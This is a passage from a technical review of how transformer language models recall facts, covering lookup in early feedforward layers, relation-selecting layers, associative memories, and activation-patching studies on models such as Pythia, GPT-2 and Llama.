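k = h_Ruth + h_Brett + …

with one term for every baseball player the model knows. Then k·h_Ruth = 1, while k·h_Duncan = 0. The neuron would look like a general detector of baseball players, yet its key would be a list, and a player missing from training would have no term in it. Switching it off would harm the answers for all baseball players at once. Damage to many entities is therefore compatible with per-entity lookup, which makes ablation results harder to interpret.

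The team did find a baseball neuron in layer 5. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Setting the neuron to its average activation raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284 on baseball players, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559.

The neuron amplifies what earlier layers have already computed, because its key partly matches the direction it writes and the direction the readout uses. When the team removed those directions from the key, the neuron still separated baseball players from the others 83% of the time, so it probably adds new information as well. On Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in "External Links", so it is not purely about baseball.

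A neuron of this kind fits the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, but the strong form of that hypothesis fails. If the first layers did pure hashing, the sport would be unreadable there and would become readable suddenly at the lookup. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the sport from the internal vectors, on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. Even on the summed tokens, before any of the five layers, the probe was right about 50% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so some name tokens evidently carry a hint of the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 that is partly due to the baseball neuron.

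Names of people the model has learned about also produced larger feedforward outputs than names of people it hasn't, as early as layer 1. Pure hashing should instead treat all names alike. This is weaker evidence, because a model might hash names more efficiently if they appear often in training.

One prediction of the hashing hypothesis did hold, since the layers broke the equation for swapped surnames. The team compared the midpoint of a layer's outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. They scaled the distance so that 0% means the two midpoints coincide and 100% means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary unknown names. Most layers scored 60 to 70%. Any non-linear layer will separate the midpoints to some extent, so these scores should be compared with the 20 to 40% that the team measured after randomly shuffling the weights.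 Training has apparently taught the layers to separate names that share a token. In the residual stream, which also retains the original sum, the distance rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

Another experiment came closest to testing per-entity lookup. If the baseball neuron relies on a separate term for each player, it should respond to the part of a player's vector that no other athlete shares. The team removed from each athlete's vector the part that lay in the space spanned by the roughly 1,500 others. The neuron still picked out baseball players from the remainder about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One of the researchers later realised that this result could be illusory. If all baseball players share a "baseball" direction and each vector also contains a lot of noise, 1,500 noisy vectors may not capture that direction fully. Some of it would survive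 the removal, and the neuron could be responding to that instead of to a separate term for each player.

The team thinks there may be some truth in a partial version, in which early layers mostly hash but also begin to reveal the sport, and later layers strengthen that signal. They add that this version is extremely hard to falsify, which also limits how much the positive results can support it.

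### A table with no further structure

Models start from an embedding table, which holds one vector for each token. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the early feedforward layers extend this table to names, which they call "multi-token embedding". The layers map a string such as "Michael Jordan" to a vector from which later parts of the model can extract his attributes. The researchers' best guess is that there isn't much more to find about how the layers do this. They recommend studying what the vectors represent and treating the layers that produce them as a black box.

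When a task has a general solution, a network may compute useful intermediate quantities on the way, such as edges when it recognises an image. Google DeepMind's team argues that a purely arbitrary set of facts has no such quantities, which is a reason to expect lookup. A layer can represent either the name it received or, with varying accuracy, the answer. Features such as "the first name is George" also persist through the five layers, but they do little to determine the sport.

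If the model looks up each answer, researchers should find no structure, and Nanda and colleagues found little after six to seven months of full-time work. This is weak evidence on its own, because they could also have found little if the model used a mechanism nobody had thought of. It is somewhat stronger because they also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, which requires pure memorisation, and these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. In a later comment on the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and recommended looking for other approaches to interpretability.

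The study is narrow, as its authors acknowledge. It covers one relation with three possible answers, and they extrapolate from athletes to other facts, though they think earlier research broadly supports this. They examined 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons, so many accounts could fit the data. The layers presumably store much else, since the authors expect Pythia to contain more than 50,000 facts in total.

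The small number of answers also weakens the link to the counting argument. Choosing one of three sports for 1,500 athletes takes fewer than 2,400 bits. A single vector in Pythia, with 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, can hold about 41,000 bits, so the case for lookup in this study rests on the AND problem, not on the amount of information. Capitals are almost all distinct, so a "Warsaw" neuron could not serve hundreds of entities as the baseball neuron does. But a country's name is often a single token, in which case the model has no AND to compute.

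### How early layers assemble words and names

Ordinary words pose the same problem as names. The tokenizer may split "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and the word's meaning can't be derived from the meanings of these pieces. A model that understands the word must have stored what the combination means. If early layers do this for thousands of words, it is more plausible that they also do it for people's names.

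Feucht, whose later work on vector arithmetic supports the general rule, also found signs that models store entities separately. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to read the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. In the early layers, the probes worked well for most tokens, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", for both the current token and the preceding ones. Accuracy also dropped at the last token of words split into several tokens, but not at "Star". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

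The drop could also mean that the model moves the tokens to a form that a linear probe cannot read. In Pythia, the first name remained readable up to layer 6, so the pieces don't always disappear this early. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the drop to list a model's stored words and names. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or names, but they made up under 2% of all the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. The drop occurs regularly, but it is a poor way to detect individual entries. The tests on facts also used only entities that the models knew.

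Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *From Tokens to Words*. They took the vector at the last token of a word split into several tokens in Llama-2-7B and inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the complete word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For about 23% of the words, this failed at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues infer that the model has an "inner lexicon" that is larger than its list of tokens but doesn't cover every word.

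Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether feedforward layers supply the entries. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feedforward outputs that decoded to the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, yet the share of words that emerged in the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing an equal number of random outputs had little effect. The test is slightly circular, because they chose outputs that decode to the word and then checked whether the word could still be decoded.

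Their experiment on capitals avoids this problem. They took country names that are normally one token, split them into several, and asked for the capital of each country. The model answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random feedforward outputs, and to 41% when they removed the ones that decode to the country's name. The model evidently needs these outputs to find the capital. But they carry the identity of the country, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model, once it has recognised Poland, looks up Warsaw or reaches it by a general step.

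*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of split words that share one piece. "Poor" (po + or) and "error" (err + or) have the same ending, but Llama-2-7B reconstructs the first well and the second badly. When they copied the attention output of layer 1 from "poor" into the run on "error", the later vector moved towards "poor". Over all such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in the earlier piece, and the feedforward layer combines it with the last one. Attention and feedforward layers had these same roles in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6 to 30% of layers. Nanda and colleagues had described the same order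 of events for athletes.

Busigin and Pinter nevertheless argue against a table. They multiplied the feedforward output of layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4, and the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly up to a factor of 1 and then declined. They conclude that the lack of a threshold rules out retrieval of discrete entries, which seems too strong. If a layer retrieves the vector for "poor" from a table, adding half of it can still move the stream about halfway, so a smooth response to scaling gives little information about how the layer chose the vector. A more informative test would be to change the layer's input gradually from "po" to "err" and see whether the output jumps from one word to the other.

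Their method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so they could not test names like "Michael Jordan", which have none. A 2025 method called Entity Lens, described in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), reconstructs multi-token names from the model's representation of the entity. This supports the idea that one vector comes to represent the whole name, but it doesn't show whether the layers that produce the vector also add the person's sport or a country's capital.

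## The case for stored entities read out by a general selector

A vector that stands for the whole of "Michael Jordan" may already hold the answers to common questions about him, such as his sport, team and draft year. Later layers would then only have to select the answer that completes the prompt, and could do so the same way for every athlete. Ravfogel and colleagues give the most exact version of this third view. They designed such a selector, proved how long the vectors need to be, and then checked whether ordinary training produces the same arrangement.

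### One block for each relation

In their design, a subject's vector consists of blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. Suppose there are only two relations, capital and language, and each code has two numbers. If Warsaw has the code (1,0) and the Polish language has (0,1), the vector for Poland is

(1,0 | 0,1)

When the prompt asks for the capital, the feedforward layer adds −10 to both numbers in the language block and then turns negative numbers into zero:

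(1,0 | 0,1) → (1,0 | −10,−9) → (1,0 | 0,0)

Only Warsaw's code remains. When the prompt asks for the language, the layer adds −10 to the capital block instead and leaves (0,0 | 0,1). The procedure doesn't depend on the country, so if the blocks contain the codes for France, the same weights return Paris or French.

The version in the proof uses codes made of 1s and −1s. Each relation has a number j, which attention adds to the subject's vector as one extra coordinate. For each block ℓ, the layer then computes a penalty

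f = 2·|ℓ − j|

which is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for every other block. It replaces each number c in the block with

max(0, c − f) − max(0, −c − f)

If f is 0, this gives back c. If f is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because c is always 1 or −1. The layer adds the blocks, only one of which is now non-zero, and the model outputs the entity whose code matches best.

The codes can be short. Twelve binary digits are enough to tell 4,096 answers apart, and the proof uses six times as many to keep the codes well separated. A code of 72 digits has a score of 72 when compared with itself, and the proof shows that one can choose the codes so that no two different ones score above 54. For N subjects and R relations, the length of each vector comes to

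d = 6·R·log₂N + 1

or O(R log N) if we ignore constant factors. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only six numbers to each block.

For any one relation, this is the simple selector the affine hypothesis allows. The layer needs its non-linear function only to switch between relations.

The selector could also be a set of attention heads, one for each relation. Each head would copy the right block from the subject token when the prompt contains its relation. The head in layer 16 of Pythia that copied the sport from an athlete's name would fit this version of the design. So a readable answer in the subject's vector is not yet evidence that a feedforward layer selects it.

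If each answer belongs to only one subject and one relation, the model needs no selector at all. Ravfogel and colleagues show that it can then use these vectors:

subject = (v, 0)
relation = (0, u)
answer = (v, u)

Here v is a code for the subject and u is a code for the relation. Adding the relation's vector to the subject's gives exactly the answer's vector, as in the relation vector hypothesis. But every answer's vector must contain the code of its subject, so this works only for one-to-one relations, the same limit Merullo and colleagues encountered with nationality.

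### What training produces

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. In their memorisation experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues paired 4,096 subjects at random with answers drawn from the same 4,096 entities. For 16 relations, the proof's formula gives 1,153 dimensions, but the trained model needed only 128 when the subject vectors were learned and 512 when they were random and frozen.

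The size of the feedforward layer gives a rough idea of where the facts are stored. The layer has about 131,000 weights at 128 dimensions and about 2.1 million at 512. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an empirical estimate that language models store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, the smaller layer could hold about 262,000 bits, far fewer than the roughly 690,000 the facts require. The table of learned subject vectors, with about 524,000 numbers, could hold more than a million bits. This suggests that most of the facts are in the subject vectors, but only tentatively, because the estimate comes from other models.

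A second experiment varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and searched for the smallest dimension d at which the model reached 95% accuracy. With learned vectors, d grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen vectors, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the feedforward layer had a fixed width, and with the square root of that number if the width grew with d. The frozen-vector results are what we would expect if the weights have to store the facts, because the number of weights grows with d when the width is fixed and with d² when the width grows too.

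They also fitted a linear map for each relation, from a subject's vector to its answer, and tested it on held-out subjects. The maps were right almost every time with learned vectors, but accuracy was at chance with frozen ones. Because the pairings are random, the other subjects give practically no hint about a new subject's answer. The map must therefore get the answer from the new subject's learned vector, which must store it in the same format as the other subjects' vectors do.

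To see whether the model itself uses this format, the researchers changed a subject's vector just enough for the map of one relation to give a different answer. The model gave the new answer when asked about that relation and mostly kept its old answers to other questions. They combined the two success rates into a single score, which was high in every model with enough capacity. These scores are somewhat favourable, because the researchers tried several versions of the edit for each model and reported the best.

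The last test checks whether the feedforward layer contains any of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained model, drew new random answers for all subjects, and calculated subject vectors that hold the new answers in the old format. Without further training, the model recalled the new facts with what they call "substantial accuracy". If the layer had stored the old pairings, the model would have been right about once in 4,096 attempts. This test is the best evidence for a general selector because it changes every fact without changing the layer.

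The new answers came from the same 4,096 entities, so the test shows that the layer handles new pairings, not answers it has never produced. The procedure failed in models trained with frozen vectors, but this control provides little evidence about the layer. Those vectors have no readable format to copy, so the calculated vectors were close to random.

### Mistakes when the vectors are too short

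A selector and a lookup table should make different mistakes when they lack capacity. If a subject's vector has too few dimensions for separate blocks, the blocks overlap and the selector returns a mixture of that subject's answers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with 16 relations and too few dimensions, then classified the models' errors. The table pairs models of similar accuracy.

| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that give the same subject's answer to another relation | Median rank of the correct answer, on errors |
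|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

An example of this kind of error is answering "Polish" when asked for the capital of Poland. Only 0.37% of random errors would be of this kind. With 48 dimensions, the model gave 36% of its probability to the correct answer and 34% to the subject's other answers, so it had found the right subject but could not isolate the right block. Models with frozen vectors also make this mistake much more often than chance, so only how large a share of the errors it makes up distinguishes the two mechanisms.

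Ravfogel and colleagues liken their models' errors to those of language models that confuse one capital with another. But confusing capitals is a different mistake, in which the relation is right and the country is wrong, as when GPT-2 Medium gave "Vienna" for Armenia. In their own models with learned vectors, only 3 to 5% of errors were answers that belong to a similar subject. One likely reason is that their entities have no types, so any of the 4,096 entities can be the answer to any question, whereas a real model can rule out "Polish" as a capital because it isn't a city. Real models might therefore avoid most of the errors that dominate here, leaving the confusions between cities. Ravfogel and colleagues leave the test on pretrained models to future work.

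### Storing the facts in the weights

Other theoretical work puts the facts in the weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study matrices and feedforward layers that work as associative memories. (Bietti is also one of Ravfogel's co-authors.) In its simplest form, such a memory is a sum with one term per fact:

W = v_Warsaw·k_Polandᵀ + v_Paris·k_Franceᵀ + …

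Multiplying W by Poland's vector k_Poland gives approximately v_Warsaw if the countries' vectors are nearly orthogonal. The formal model in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, which has one neuron for each country, is the special case in which they are exactly orthogonal.

Nichani and colleagues proved that the capacity of these memories is proportional to the number of parameters. A one-layer transformer can answer every question if the number of either its attention weights or its feedforward weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, so even in this theory the facts need not be in the feedforward layer. The theory assumes that subject vectors are random and fixed, and that no answer belongs to two relations. Ravfogel and colleagues dropped both assumptions and used fixed vectors only as a control.

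A name such as "Michael Jordan" has no token of its own whose vector could store its facts. The first layers of a real model are therefore in much the same position as a model with fixed token vectors, even though real models learn theirs.

Some evidence suggests that real feedforward layers meet the condition for associative memory. *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?* measures the angles between activation vectors at the second feedforward matrix, the V in FFN(x) = V·σ(Kx). It reports relatively high orthogonality (many angles close to 90°) in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama-2-7B. This makes storage in the weights feasible, but the vectors could be nearly orthogonal for other reasons.

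The theory of such memories long fell well short of what training achieves. According to Hazy Research, earlier designs needed more than 100 times as many parameters as trained layers when the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, and they failed completely when the spread was uneven. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* closes much of this gap with a layer that works in two steps. The first step maps each subject to a compressed version of its answer's vector, and the second expands it with a linear map. The layer counts as storing a fact if its output scores higher with the right answer than with any other:

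⟨FFN(k_Poland), v_Warsaw⟩ > ⟨FFN(k_Poland), v⟩ for every other answer v

The expanding map is the same for all facts, so even this table has a shared part. A single measure of the separation between the answers' vectors predicts the layer's required size with an R² above 97%, for both designed and trained layers. A model can therefore store the capitals in a smaller table if their vectors are well separated.

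The researchers then replaced one fact-storing layer with another in a one-layer transformer. Without further training, the model gave the new facts accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, replacing the layer got about twice the editing score of established methods that adjust the existing weights. The paper also finds a trade-off between how many facts a layer can hold and how well the rest of a transformer can use it.

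Ravfogel and colleagues did the reverse in their freezing test. They kept the feedforward layer and replaced the subject vectors, and the facts changed with the vectors. Here the researchers replaced the layer, and the facts changed with it. The results don't conflict, because each group set up its transformer to store the facts in a particular place. A transformer can evidently work either way, and neither experiment shows which way a pretrained model works.

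### General layer, separate facts

If the selector view is right, the feedforward layer is general, but the model still stores each entity's facts separately, in that entity's vector. This partly favours the general rule, because the same weights serve Poland and France, and a new country needs no new neurons. But it also favours lookup, because the model has to store "Warsaw" in Poland's vector, and having learned a hundred other capitals doesn't help. By the test of Google DeepMind's team, the task as a whole is still pure memorisation, at least with random facts, even though one part of the model treats all subjects alike. On this view, correcting Poland's capital would mean changing one block of Poland's vector, not the layer.

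This view doesn't predict a relation vector in the feedforward output. In the design with blocks, the layer's output for Poland is the code for Warsaw, so patching it into a prompt about China should produce "Warsaw". In GPT-2 Medium, however, a feedforward output from Poland helped produce "Beijing". The attention version of the selector might explain this result if the patched vector acts as the request for a capital and attention heads in the last layers then copy the capital from the token "China". Merullo and colleagues left attention running in those layers, so their experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

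Storing answers in blocks also affects two-step questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" After the first selection, the model has a code that identifies the wife, but not the vector that contains her own blocks. Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways to finish within a single pass through the model. Either the vector for x can hold the answers to all two-step questions, which requires 256 blocks for 16 relations, or each feedforward layer can have a neuron for every pair of subject and relation, which means looking up each answer again. If the model first writes down the wife's name, it can retrieve her vector and use the small selector a second time.

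Their experiments support this. They used one-layer transformers with 256 dimensions, trained on 2,048 subjects and questions of up to four steps. The models with learned vectors were nearly perfect when they wrote out the intermediate answers, but when they had to answer directly, their accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

The same limit would fit the result in Gemma-3-4B-it, where replacing "Texas" with "California" at the final token produced "California" rather than "Sacramento". If the final token held only a code for the state's name, changing that code would not also supply the state's capital. This is speculative, since Gemma has many layers and could retrieve the second fact in other ways.

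### Signs of blocks in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for readable answers in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They used 42 relations and 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained an affine map from the subject's vector at a given layer to the output vector of the answer's first token. They tested each map on unseen subjects and ranked the result against the model's whole vocabulary.

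At the best layer in Qwen3-14B, the right token came first in 66% of cases for people and in 46% for films. The lowest figure in any model was 33%, for films in Qwen2.5-0.5B. These results are far above chance, but much less accurate than the nearly perfect readout in the small trained models.

The answers also became easier to read further up the network. When the subject was a person, the average of 1/rank rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer, which was typically between half and four-fifths of the way through the model. So the embedding table doesn't hold everything, and the layers in between add to the subject's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues expect this especially for names that span several tokens. On this reading, lookup in earlier layers could fill the blocks that a later selector reads.

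Because they had compiled these facts with the help of a language model, Claude, they repeated the test on T-REx, a collection based on Wikipedia and Wikidata. They kept only facts whose answer was among the model's top three predictions. In three models, the maps ranked the right token first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

The maps were right about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks, but only 30 to 42% of the time for genre and place of birth. A person's language often follows from their country, and sometimes from their name, so a map that reads "Japan" from a vector can answer "Japanese" even if there is no separate block for language. Random pairings rule out such shortcuts in the small models, but they remain possible with real facts. A fairer baseline for languages would be the most common answer among people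 from the same country.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model on about 184,000 ordinary sentences stating the same real-world facts, and it memorised 99.4% of them. For subjects left out when fitting the maps, the maps ranked the right token first 71% of the time when applied to the input vectors, but only 52% of the time when applied to the vectors after the layer. They suggest that the layer's role at the subject's position is to predict the next word, which is usually not the answer. When each entity had a single token of its own, readout accuracy rose above 97%. This fits the idea that a vector can hold its entity's answers more easily when the entity's name doesn't share tokens with other names, though the shortcuts between related facts remain possible here.

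Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. In their small models, they changed the vectors and saw the answers change, but they did not run this experiment on Llama, Qwen or Phi-4. A map that finds "physicist" in a person's vector shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model gets its answer by selecting it.

Retrieval in large models may also be less orderly than a single selecting step. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) study the sequence of steps a model must apply to an entity's vector before it can produce a given attribute. They find that the process is redundant and spread out, with gaps between the steps. If pretrained models do have a general selector, it is probably not one small feedforward layer like the one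 in the proof.

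## Whether the two sides describe the same layers and tokens

The main evidence for a relation vector comes from Merullo and colleagues, who patched the last quarter of GPT-2 Medium's layers at the final token. The main evidence for lookup comes from the athlete study, which traced the sport to the first quarter of Pythia 2.8B's layers, at the last token of the athlete's name.

| | Patching study | Athlete study |
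|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) |
| Feedforward layers | 18 to 23 | 2 to 6 |
| Position | Final token | Last subject token |
| Text available there | The whole prompt | The name and whatever precedes it |
| Apparent role | Turn a country into its capital | Make an athlete's sport readable |

Both findings can be true. A model could look up facts about Poland at the token "Poland" and then apply a general step at the token "is". Much of the dispute would then come from talking about "the feedforward layers" as a whole when each study examined only some of them. But this comparison doesn't rule out that the late layers also contain their own lookup table.

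### Following Poland through the model

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The capital of Poland is", the vector at "Poland" can already reflect the words "capital of". In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name comes first, so the layers at "Jordan" have no information about which fact is needed.

The order seems to matter little for the late step. Lv and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-2 small with prompts of the form "X's capital is". The same attention heads were important, and the constant part of the layer-10 feedforward output pointed from country to capital almost exactly as before (a similarity of 0.944 instead of 0.946). But the country's own probability after layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to about 5%, because the model now gave more probability to the word "located". Adding worked examples removed this difference.

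*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes how the last subject token and the final token work together in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Early feedforward layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token, a process called enrichment. In GPT-2 XL, setting the outputs of these layers to zero at that token cut the share of subject-related words among the vector's top 50 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. The final token receives information about the relation first and about the subject later, and attention then usually extracts the requested attribute.

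Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured this delay in four newer models. The prompts asked for capitals, official languages, chemical symbols and five kinds of word form, such as the past tense. At every second layer, Agarwal replaced the vector at the final token with one from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed. Suppose the original prompt is "The capital of France is". A vector from "The official language of France is" transfers the relation if the model now answers "French". A vector from "The capital of Japan is" transfers the entity if it answers "Tokyo". Agarwal counted the relation or entity as controlling the answer from the first tested layer where more than 40% of its transfers succeeded, if the next tested layer also passed 40%.

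| Model | Layers in model | Relation in control from | Entity in control from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 | 10 |

The relation therefore takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity, or 31 to 44% of the model's depth. (The paper calls these "tested layers", but Agarwal tested only every other layer, so the gap spans five to eight tested ones.) The order was the same in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers. Most of that variation comes from the relation, whose starting point in Llama-3-8B moved from layer 4 to layer 14 as the threshold rose, while the entity's stayed at 18 or 20. Information about the relation seems to build up more gradually than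 information about the entity, which arrives fairly suddenly.

In a control, Agarwal moved a vector from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. At the best layer in each model, the answer was "French", or its equivalent in other prompts, in 79 to 86% of cases. The model gave the other prompt's answer, such as "Japanese", in at most 11%. The vector from the middle of the Japan run therefore carried the request for a language without carrying Japan's answer. This resembles the transfer from Poland to China in GPT-2 Medium, but Agarwal moved the whole residual stream vector rather than a feedforward output, and later layers still had to produce the answer. The result is good evidence that prompts about different countries share a representation of the request, but not that they share a step from country to capital.

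Agarwal then compared the final token with the entity's token. In the early layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while replacing the final token's vector did so in about 2.4%. In the late layers, the rates were 2 to 4% at the entity's token and 88 to 97% at the final token. The effect moved from one token to the other at or close to the layer where the entity began to determine the answer in the first experiment. Agarwal concludes that the entity information is present from the earliest layers and that the delay is "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge".

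That goes somewhat further than the experiment allows. Replacing the vector at "France" before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the patch has to work there however little the vector contains. Success in the early layers shows that the vector identifies Japan, but not that it already holds "Tokyo". The model turns the last layer's vector at the final token into its prediction, so replacing that vector has to change the answer too. In the late layers, even vectors from unrelated prompts overwrote the answer in up to 92 to 97% of cases. The informative result is where the effect moves from "France" to the final token.

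Together, these studies suggest roughly the following sequence for "The capital of Poland is", although they used different models:

| Depth | At "Poland" | At "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The country's identity, to which feedforward layers add attributes | Little about the country; the request begins to arrive |
| Middle | The country and many of its attributes | The request for a capital |
| Late | Replacing this vector no longer changes the answer | The country, its capital or both, and finally the answer |

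Only the last cell is uncertain. When a vector from the Japan prompt starts to produce "Tokyo", it may contain "Tokyo", or it may contain "Japan", from which the remaining layers find the capital. Both cases produce the same word, so Agarwal's patches can't be used to distinguish them.

### What feedforward layers add at the final token

Chughtai and colleagues studied the final token in Pythia 2.8B, the model from the athlete study, and their ten relations included the sport an athlete plays. The two studies therefore cover both positions for the same relation in the same model. For 106 prompts, Chughtai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output to measure how much that component directly raises each word's score.

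Some attention heads read from the subject and raised its attributes regardless of the question. One still raised "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read from the relation and raised many of its typical answers regardless of the subject, and a third group did both. Like the heads that read from the relation, the feedforward layers at the final token raised many of its typical answers without favouring the correct one.

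A made-up example shows why adding such contributions can work:

| Contribution to the score | London | Paris | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, England | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| From the relation, capital of | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The subject's contribution alone gives "London" and "English" about 49% each. Adding the other contribution raises "London" to 91%, although neither is enough on its own to single it out.

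After "England has the capital city of", the real feedforward outputs raised Budapest, Oslo, Birmingham, Belfast and Cincinnati most in total. Warsaw was in the top 40, but London wasn't in the top 50. This looks more like a vector for cities than one for capitals, and the vector that Merullo and colleagues patched could be read the same way. The list contains several English cities, including Manchester and Leeds, which might be a trace of the subject or might just be common in English text.

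Feedforward layers supplied about 30% of the correct answer's score, more than any of the three groups of heads (18%, 24% and 27%). That share can overstate how much the layers help pick London over other cities, because a vector that raises every city's score equally also raises London's. The contribution still matters, since the model also has to rule out words that aren't cities. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of the feedforward layers, the loss on capitals rose by 223%, compared with 67% when they removed the heads that read from the subject.

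These measurements cover only direct effects on the word scores, but a feedforward output could also change what later layers do. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues exchanged the feedforward outputs at the final token between prompts about different athletes and found no significant effect on average. The subject mattered for some other relations, and they leave those cases unexplained. Sports may also be an easy case for a general layer, because so many athletes share each answer.

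The division between the two positions is also less clean in a larger model, Pythia 6.9B. There, a head that reads from the words "plays the sport of" promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those words from receiving information from the name, the head promoted the same sports for every name. Information about the athlete's sport had evidently moved from the name to the words in between before the final token read them. "The capital of Poland is" has no words between the country and the final token, so information about the country cannot take this indirect route.

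Lv and colleagues also found a late feedforward layer in GPT-2 small that moves the output towards the answer, but the layers on either side of it have different effects. Their fit for layer 9, just before it, gives a positive weight to only three of the layer's thirteen inputs. The largest weight belongs to the attention head that brings in the country and some capitals, so the layer slightly strengthens that head's output while weakening most of the others. Layer 11, the last layer, lowers the answer's probability. The constant part of its feedforward output points towards an average of all words, weighted by how common they are (a similarity of 0.933), and subtracting this part raised the capital's probability from 15.5% to 25.9%. Lv and colleagues suggest that this constant part protects the model from large losses when it is confident and wrong.

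They also found a shared step for products and their developers, such as iPhone and Apple, with a similarity of 0.635 at layer 8. Many products can have the same developer, but each of the 14 products in their test had a different one, so the result doesn't show whether the relation vector extends beyond one-to-one relations.

### Step by step or directly

The switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at the final token looks like a calculation with a visible intermediate result. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for such results in questions that need two steps. They gave the models ten worked examples and analysed only cases where the model could answer each step separately. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, when a question asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite becomes readable before the Spanish word.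 When the question asks for the birth year of a film's director, the year appears without any readable trace of the director. Most individual examples clearly followed one pattern or the other.

To explain the difference, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a single offset for each task, from the input vector of the question word to the output vector of the answer's first token. When the offset worked well on unseen examples of a task, the model tended to show little sign of the intermediate result (r² = 0.65). The average r² over several other models was similar. Models apparently tend to skip the intermediate step when a single offset roughly connects the question to the answer.

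This is weaker support for relation vectors than it first appears, because the offset spans the whole network and doesn't show which layer or position adds it. The offset can also fit well without choosing the right answer. Directors' birth years fall within a narrow range, so their output vectors may be similar, and one offset could land near all of them without distinguishing the directors. The weak relationship between fit and accuracy (r² = 0.10) is consistent with this. The logit lens may also miss a director whose name the model represents in another form, although Khandelwal and Pavlick report that an intervention supports their interpretation.

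Their result is, however, a reason not to assume that the sequence in GPT-2 Medium is typical. The same model can process two questions with the same logical structure in different ways, so finding a readable "Poland" before "Warsaw" in one task is little evidence that the same sequence occurs in another.

### If the country arrives without its capital

Merullo and colleagues speculate about how their mechanism could fit with enrichment. Usually, they suggest, the early layers add the capital to the vector at "Poland", and attention extracts it from there. When enrichment isn't possible, attention would copy the plain subject to the final token, and later feedforward layers would have to turn it into the answer. "Poland" would then be visible at the final token before "Warsaw", as it is in GPT-2 Medium.

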